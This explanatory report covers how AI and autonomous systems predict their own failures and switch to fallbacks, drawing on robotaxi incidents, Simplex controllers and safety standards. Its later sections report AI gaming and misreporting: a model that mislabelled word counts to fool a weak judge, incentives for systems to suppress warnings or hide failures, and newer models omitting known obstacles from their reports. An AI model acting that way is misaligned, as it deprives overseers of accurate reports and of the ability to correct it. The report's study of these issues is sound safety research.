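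Measurement is much harder when the acceptable risk is very small. If two monitors never miss the same failure in 300 independent trials, developers can be 95% confident only that the joint miss rate is below about 1%. To show it is below one in a million, they would need about three million failures without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. At that level, developers also have to look for causes that could disable both components and change the design to remove them, as hardware designers do.

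## What should a system do once it predicts a failure?

A warning is useful only if the system can do something better than carry on. The alternative, which engineers call a fallback, is a safer behaviour such as stopping, declining to answer or handing over to a person. Fallbacks have drawbacks and can themselves fail, so a system should not switch to one at every sign of trouble.

### When to switch

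Suppose a system will fail with probability p if it carries on, and a failure costs C. The expected cost of carrying on is pC. The fallback costs c every time the system uses it, for instance in lost time. It also fails with probability q, which adds a further cost of C, so its expected cost is c + qC. Switching is cheaper when

pC > c + qC, or p > c/C + q

If C is 1,000 and c is 5, a fallback that fails 1% of the time gives a threshold of 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015. If the fallback fails 20% of the time, the threshold is 0.205. A system with a 10% chance of failure should use the first fallback (an expected loss of 15 instead of 100) but not the second (205 instead of 100). In this example, the fallback's failure rate affects the threshold much more than c does, since doubling c would raise the first threshold only to 0.02.

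C. K. Chow of IBM worked out the simple case, in which the fallback never fails, for machines that recognise printed characters. His rule, called the reject option and published in its best-known form in 1970, is that the machine should refuse to name a character when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of refusing divided by the cost of an error. If sending an envelope to a clerk costs 2 cents and misdelivering it costs 50 cents, the machine should refuse when its chance of error is above 4%. Grimmett and colleagues used a rule with a slightly lower threshold, because it counts the cost of stopping only when the stop was needless.

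The rule requires p to be a true probability. If an overconfident language model estimates its chance of failure at 1% when the true figure is 10%, a threshold of 0.015 lets it continue with an expected loss of 100, although the fallback would have limited the loss to 15. Overestimating the chance of failure can also increase the expected loss. In the example based on the Munich driving data, a raw score of 0.9 meant a true probability of only about 2.4% on the road. A car that treated the score as a probability would switch even to the fallback that fails 20% of the time, raising its expected loss from 24 to 205.

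Calibration is hard to check at low probabilities. If the threshold is 1.5%, engineers need to know whether cases with that score fail about 1.5% of the time, but 200 such cases would contain only three failures on average.

Engineers also have to measure q in the situations that trigger warnings, because the same conditions may make the fallback less reliable. Suppose fog raises a car's chance of failure to 10%. If pulling over fails only 1% of the time, the car should pull over. But if the fog also makes it hard to find a safe place to stop, and pulling over fails 20% of the time, the car should keep driving unless it has a better fallback.

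### Abstaining, asking and stopping

Abstaining is often the easiest fallback for software that answers questions, but it works only if a person or another component can proceed without the answer. A program that sorts photographs can leave one unlabelled, but when a car's vision software abstains from judging whether the road is clear, something else has to slow the car.

The cause of a failure also limits the choice of fallback. As Ferreira and colleagues explain, a backup sensor can replace a faulty camera. But if an object belongs to a category the network has never learned, the fallback must not depend on getting a better answer.

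A robot that predicts a failure early enough may not need a fallback, because it can take another route, as with the planner in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*.

Asking a person requires someone who is free, a working connection, and enough time to understand the situation. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their assistants intervene. Network delays varied between companies.

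People can also give bad advice. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but Senator Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

A driverless car's usual fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that this term, from an industry standard for driving automation, means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. A car that stops in a traffic lane can meet the definition even if it blocks an ambulance.

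The robotaxi company Cruise, then mostly owned by General Motors, chose between fallbacks according to how much of its driving ability a car had left. A technical report by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes five levels:

| Level | What the car can still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | Continues until the end of the shift |
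| 2 | Finish its trip, with stricter limits if necessary | Returns to the depot for repair |
| 3 | Pull over safely | Parks at the side of the road |
| 4 | Drive partly on its secondary system | Slows gradually and steers away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Stop | Brakes quickly in its own lane |

Each step down the table requires less from the damaged car but tends to leave it in a worse place. The levels also depend on the car correctly identifying what has gone wrong.

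### Switching to a simpler controller

Some machines can't just stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be another way of controlling it. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other. It works as follows:

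1. Before the machine runs, engineers calculate a safety envelope, which is a set of states (such as positions and speeds) from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe.
2. While the machine runs, the complex controller proposes a command.
3. A verified piece of decision logic calculates the state to which the command would lead.
4. If that state is inside the envelope, the machine carries out the command. If not, the simple controller takes over.

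Suppose a delivery robot is 5 metres from a wall and moving at 2 metres per second. Its simple controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared. If the complex controller proposes to hold the speed for one second, the robot will then be 3 metres from the wall and need 2 metres to stop, so the decision logic accepts the command. If the complex controller instead proposes to speed up steadily to 3 metres per second over that second, the robot will be 2.5 metres from the wall and need 4.5 metres to stop, so the decision logic rejects the command and the robot brakes.

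The first command might still be a mistake, since the robot could be heading for the wrong room, but Simplex does not have to detect this. Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it is often impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but that a doubtful command is safe to carry out if the machine can recover afterwards. Simplex can therefore protect a machine without predicting its errors.

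Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which engineers had relied on for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The envelope is valid only if the machine behaves as the engineers assumed. Damage can change that behavior, as when a worn wheel adds friction. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), therefore adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's movements differ from its mathematical model's predictions. If the difference passes a limit, the system switches to the backup controller, even if the machine is still inside the envelope. The monitor works even when the complex controller's commands are wrong, because it measures only how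 the machine responds to them. The backup controller is also designed to tolerate limited damage.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) presents another successor, which replaces advance verification of the backup controller with checks made while the machine is running. Engineers can then use backups that work well but are difficult to verify, such as neural networks. Runtime assurance is the general name for such methods.

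### Simplex or a learned failure predictor?

Simplex can guarantee safety if its assumptions hold, whereas a learned predictor gives only a probability. Simplex also needs no record of failures. But to use it, engineers need a good model of the machine, a safe backup and a way to calculate the envelope. A predictor can be trained without any of these, although the system still needs a fallback to act on the warning.

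The main weakness of Simplex is that its decision logic needs accurate information about the machine's state. Wang and colleagues assume that no sensors fail. If the delivery robot's camera software misses a glass wall, the robot appears to have plenty of room, so the decision logic accepts a command that will cause a collision. Ferreira and colleagues make the same criticism of traditional safety monitors, which often rely on the machine's perception being correct. A failure predictor like the drone's addresses this problem by estimating when the distance measurements are unreliable. A robot could use both, for example by allowing a larger safety margin when the predictor gives a high score.

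The two methods also intervene for different reasons. Simplex may let a robot continue with a hopeless plan as long as it can still stop, while a failure predictor may interrupt a robot that is about to drop a cup, even if the robot is in no danger.

A similar design works for software when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Sha's example is a fast, unverified program that sorts a list. A small verified component lets the program rearrange items but not change them, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct. Many questions people ask language models have no such check, so the decision to abstain or ask for help has to depend on a prediction of error.

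### How much warning is enough?

The lead time has to cover everything between the warning and the end of the fallback. A driver who has been reading has to look up, understand the traffic and then act. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Takeover times vary widely, though. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers asked to take over when nothing was urgent took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

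Drivers may also need time to drive well after they take the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

The seven-second warning from Munich is therefore long enough for a typical takeover but too short for the slowest drivers. The more recent driving predictor by Liang and colleagues gave an average warning of only 1.4 to 1.7 seconds, too short for most people. According to the report Cruise filed, even someone already driving typically takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

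An automatic fallback can use a much shorter warning. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs 2.8 seconds to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With 1.5 seconds of warning it cannot stop in time, but it can slow to 23 kilometres per hour, which would make a collision much less severe.

Earlier warnings usually come with more false alarms, which affects which fallback is sensible. In the earlier example of 100 hours of driving, only 1.6% of the Munich predictor's warnings came before a disengagement. If each disengagement were as bad as the failure in the first example (C = 1,000), that rate would be just high enough to justify a fallback with c = 5 and q = 0.01. If C were only 100, the threshold would be 6%, and the car should ignore most of the warnings. It could still respond in a less disruptive way, such as slowing slightly.

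### The San Francisco power outage

During a power failure across nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars used the same fallback at once. The cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait until someone answers.

Waymo (2026) says in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars began detecting dark traffic lights at about noon and had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

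Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. It says the company adopted the confirmation procedure as a precaution during its early deployment, and that the procedure had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars make or how long they wait for answers, but an example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If cars send 15 requests a minute, most get an answer quickly, but at 30 a minute the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait about five minutes.

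A rule that is sensible for one car can be wrong for a fleet, because the delay changes the decision for each car. Suppose a car has a 3% chance of making a serious mistake if it crosses without asking, and that C is 1,000 and q is 0.01. If waiting for an answer takes a few seconds, a loss of 5, the threshold is 0.015 and the car should ask. If the car has to block the road for several minutes, a loss of 50, the threshold is 0.06 and it should cross without asking.

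Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the count overstates the effect of the dark signals.

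The consequences were still serious. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing, says people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. The summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

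Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on the internet and law, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so its cars have more information and send fewer requests. Both changes use information from the whole fleet, which a single car at a dark traffic light doesn't have.

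These changes address power cuts, but other conditions can affect many cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a fallback made an accident worse. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. The report that Cruise filed gives the sequence, in seconds from the robotaxi's impact:

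| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 kilometres per hour |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement and traction control activates |
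| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it, so the actual command came about half a second too late. It also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian. Koopman is more critical, noting that the car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the impact. The software did not account for how such a collision might affect the car.

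The decision to pull over followed from a mistake about where the pedestrian was. The software located impacts by using its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. At that moment, the laser sensors it relied on detected only her raised leg, so it classified the impact as a side collision. That classification triggered a stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop for a frontal collision. The car was already in that lane, but a map error caused the software to reject the location.

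Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would have detected nothing. The fallback failed because it relied on the same incorrect interpretation of the scene that had made the fallback necessary.

A different self-check finally detected that the left rear wheel was not turning in step with the others, and the car switched to a more restricted mode and stopped. Neither the check nor the rest of the software detected that someone was trapped. The check worked because it used wheel sensors, independent of the software's tracking of the pedestrian. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. But the signal came four seconds after the car had begun to move again, so the check detected a failure in progress rather than predicting one.

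The switching rule suggests that the car should have stayed where it was. Suppose the harm of blocking the lane is 5 and the harm of driving over a trapped person is 1,000. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.5%. Shortly after hitting something that might be a person, a car would need very good evidence to put the chance that low. Exponent says that an attentive driver would not have continued without finding out what had happened. Cruise acknowledged in its recall report to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2023) that its software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary.

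Remote assistants could not prevent the movement, because the car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before they had connected. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move again. Waiting for permission blocked streets during the power outage, but there is much more reason to wait after a car has hit someone, and collisions are rare enough that such requests would seldom arrive at the same time.

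## How far can self-prediction be relied on as a safety layer?

Self-prediction can add a useful layer of safety, but current predictors miss too many failures and raise too many false alarms to replace other protections. Suppose a delivery robot has 10 collisions per million trips, and a predictor with a good fallback prevents 60% of them, leaving 4. If the company then decides that the robot can safely drive faster, and the higher speed would cause 30 collisions per million trips without the predictor, the same 60% reduction leaves 12, which is more than the robot had before the predictor was added.

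### The case for a self-monitor

A self-monitor can use information that outside observers lack. Dario and colleagues sort the causes of a network's failures into interaction faults (such as use in unsuitable conditions), development faults (such as flaws left by training) and physical faults in the hardware. They note that engineers can usually recognise unsuitable conditions from the input, but that the inputs that will trigger the other faults are much harder to find. A failing chip, for example, leaves no trace in a photograph of an ordinary street, but it might affect the network's activations in a way that a monitor could detect. Similarly, a probe that Izawa and colleagues trained on activations could be used to determine how heavily a language model had been compressed, which was almost impossible to determine from the model's answers.

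Self-monitors can also catch errors on ordinary-looking inputs, which anomaly detectors are designed to accept. A second, independent measurement could catch many of these errors too. But Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network for tasks such as recognising objects in images, so they may have no second measurement to check the network against.

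The best-supported advantage of self-prediction is that it needs little computation. The VLA-TuG probe added about 0.2% to the computing time of the robot model it monitored. By contrast, OpenAI uses a separate system to check all of GPT-6 Astra's work with tools for behaviour its developers did not intend, and says this has a "significant compute cost". The two monitors look for different problems, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Still, a developer can run a probe at every step and keep a check that needs more computation for suspicious cases.

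The evidence for early warning is weaker. The OpenVLA probe tested by Rogers and colleagues often gave a warning well before recovery became impossible, but it missed many failures or raised many false alarms, depending on the threshold.

### When failures are rare

Even an accurate predictor gives mostly false alarms if the system rarely fails. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and one in 10,000 is a failure. A predictor that catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the correct decisions would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

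| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct decision | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of them to be real. If an operator spends 30 seconds on each alarm, checking them all takes 84 hours, or about 53 minutes for every failure found.

People stop checking alarms that are nearly always false. James Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995 that most participants in a laboratory task responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An operator who did the same in this case would probably look into only one of the 95 real alarms. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, said it had received reports of 80 deaths linked to medical alarms over three and a half years. One common cause was that staff had become used to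 constant false alarms.

One remedy is to send the alarms to a slower, more careful check before a person sees them. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, which a person could review. But two checks often make related mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

Frequent false alarms can also be acceptable when switching to an automatic fallback has little downside. Under the switching rule in the previous section, an alarm that is right only 0.94% of the time still justifies switching to such a fallback if a failure would be very damaging and the fallback itself almost never fails.

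Improving the system makes the problem worse. If the next version fails only once in 100,000 decisions, the same predictor gives about 10 real alarms per million decisions and still 10,000 false ones. Collecting 1,000 failures to train a new predictor would take 100 million decisions instead of 10 million. Testing the predictor also becomes harder. Even if it catches all ten failures in a million decisions, engineers can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 74% of all failures.

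The failures that remain may also be harder to predict. Dang and colleagues note that developers who know which threats a network will meet normally add examples of them to its training. The network then makes fewer of the errors that a predictor trained on the same examples could catch, and its remaining errors are more likely to be of kinds that nobody has recorded.

Engineers can create extra failures by blurring images or damaging components in a simulator, but the mix then differs from real use. Dang and colleagues had this problem when setting alarm thresholds for their image monitors. Familiar images produced few errors, while altered and novel images added many more. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold was so low that the monitor rejected every image.

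The researchers had chosen the thresholds by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of errors caught. If the answers are wrong for 90% of the images used to set the threshold, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 score of 0.95. They also tried a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of correct answers accepted, which gives a score of zero for rejecting everything.

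### When the system changes

A software update can make a failure predictor less useful even if it makes the system more reliable. Suppose a car's vision software fails 100 times per million images, 80 of them in fog, and a predictor has learned to flag fog. It catches those 80 failures and misses the other 20. An update then reduces the failures in fog to 10 but raises those elsewhere to 30. Total failures fall to 40, but failures without a warning rise from 20 to 30, so anyone who had learned to trust the system when it gave no warning would be worse off.

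Retraining a network can also change what its activations mean, which is a problem for a probe that reads them. The change isn't always large, since Gnosis, the answer-checking network described earlier, worked almost as well on a larger model from the same family. But developers can't know how large it is without testing the probe on the new version.

Engineers can retrain the predictor for each release, which may be as cheap as it was for Gnosis. For vision software, they can run the new version on old recordings and count its errors. This works less well for a complete self-driving car, because the recordings don't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had made a different decision.

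Using a predictor also affects the data for training its successor. If a robot stops whenever the failure score is high, engineers don't learn whether it would have failed. If they count these runs as successes, they will train the next predictor to rate the riskiest situations as safe. They can avoid this by restarting the flagged runs in a simulator, or by letting the robot continue in a small random share of flagged cases where a failure would do little harm.

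### What training rewards

The way developers score a system can train it to guess instead of expressing uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues consider tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so the model should always guess to maximize its score.

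Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average and gives 36 false answers. If it admits what it does not know, it scores 60 and gives no false answers, so a ranking by score favors guessing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example of the resulting behaviour. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, a popular chatbot confidently gave three different wrong titles.

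The paper proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer costs 3 points. The guesser's score falls to 64 − 108, or −44, while the model that admits uncertainty keeps its 60 points. This is equivalent to Chow's reject option, because the model should decline to answer whenever its chance of error is above 1 − t. Kalai and colleagues want the change in mainstream tests, because a few specialised tests of honesty will have little influence if all the others reward guessing.

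Training can also damage a warning signal that used to work. Language models first learn to predict text, which discourages certain kinds of miscalibration, because a model that gives some group of outputs too much probability overall can improve its training score by lowering that probability. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that graders score highly and does not discourage miscalibration in the same way. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage but less so after reinforcement learning.

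Warnings become especially unreliable if developers penalise the system for giving them. The system can then increase its reward by failing less or by warning less, and warning less is usually easier. Developers can't tell which it has done just by counting warnings. Penalising a network for a high score on a probe causes a similar problem, because after training the score may no longer predict failures. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some warning signals out of training and using them only for checks.

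A model might also conceal its failures deliberately.

### OpenAI's confessions experiment

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the penalty for admitting a failure. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking as follows:

1. The model answers a request and receives the usual reward for the quality of its answer.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties.
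3. A second model scores the confession for honesty.
4. The score affects only the reward for the confession, so admitting a failure does not reduce the reward for the answer.

In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence although the counts were wrong. Its confession stated that the model had not followed the instruction.

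For tasks like this, the researchers deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. During training, the model's answers fooled the judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted almost every violation. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same weak judge could have opposite effects. If a programming task is so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, trying to fool the grader earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model can simply show what it did. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, it earns more reward on average than a false one that works half the time.

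Averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, whereas a miss rate is the share of violations that the model failed to confess. The miss rate would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

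OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised it had made a mistake. This limits how much confessions can help predict failures. Rewarding confessions separately can remove a model's incentive to hide a failure it knows about, but it cannot make the model report one it has not noticed. Confessions also come after the answer, so they can prompt someone to review the work before using it but cannot prevent the mistake.

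In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training. The model admitted misbehavior more often after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it rarely confessed to something it had not done. Results on one test seemed to get worse, mostly because of borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. The researchers also warn that a model may answer a confession's questions honestly and still leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

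Another objection comes from a commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, who argues that if a model falsely reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer. A judge can easily confirm an admitted error in a word count, but it may be unable to tell whether a long proof or a large program has no faults. Success at confessing broken word limits is therefore limited evidence that models will confess errors in harder work.

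Newer models are not always more open about problems than older ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

Unlike most of the missed confessions, these omissions concerned obstacles that the models had detected. They also show why a company needs to retest self-reports after each update. A company that had found GPT-6 Astra's reports reliable could not assume the same of that model's successors.

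### What safety rules require

Safety rules for aircraft and cars require systems to check themselves, but also call for evidence from outside the system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. According to Valentin and colleagues, the guidance calls for monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation, although some of these requirements are still only anticipated. They take the internal representation to be the features a network computes between input and output, and consider monitoring it the least developed of the three. On their reading, EASA expects developers to combine self-monitoring with external monitoring.

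A single monitor would fall far short of aviation's safety targets. For large passenger and cargo aircraft, the target is at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. If a component would cause a catastrophe once in 100,000 hours, a monitor that catches 90% of these failures and has a perfect fallback would lower the rate to once in a million hours. Reaching once in a billion would take four such monitors with independent misses. Valentin and colleagues add that the main standard for aviation software, DO-178C, does not accept testing alone as proof that software has no errors.

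UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The system must check itself for failures and confirm that it is performing properly, for example by checking that its sensors have detected an object at their declared range. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must start bringing itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. A later UN regulation for automated driving systems in general relies heavily on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also involves audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of cars on the road.

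The international standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. For the most safety-critical functions, it sets a target of 99% coverage for single hardware faults that could directly cause harm, and 90% for hidden faults, such as a broken monitor that nobody notices until it is needed. Engineers can divide a strict safety requirement between two components if they show that the components are sufficiently independent.

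A network can misjudge a scene while its hardware works correctly, as Cruise's software did after hitting the pedestrian in San Francisco. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, therefore extends the approach to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for an argument that the component is safe enough and continued monitoring once the vehicle is in use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, independent assessment, and measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold.

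None of these documents prescribes a learned failure predictor, but a developer could include one in a safety case. The developer might claim, for instance, that the predictor catches at least 90% of severe failures in the current software version. The evidence would have to include the predictor's misses and false alarms, and how often the fallback works in the conditions that trigger warnings. Once the product is in use, the developer could track the share of severe failures that come without a warning. If that share rose above 10%, the claim would no longer hold, and the developer would have to correct the predictor or stop relying on it.

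A complete safety case would usually combine several kinds of protection, because each has different gaps.

| | Self-monitor | External monitor | Fallback controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | Errors that show in the system's internal state or self-report, including some on ordinary-looking inputs | Unusual inputs, visibly wrong behaviour and disagreement with another source | Commands that would take the machine outside its safe limits, whatever the cause |
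| Misses | Confident mistakes, problems the system has not noticed, and faults that also disable the monitor | Errors that look normal from outside, and mistakes it shares with the system | Hazards the sensors do not detect, and failures that break no safety limit, such as a wrong answer |
| Requires | Access to activations and failure records for the current version, or honest and calibrated self-reports | Separate information or another model, often more computing power, and tests of its independence | A verified safe behaviour, a good model of the machine and accurate measurements of its state |
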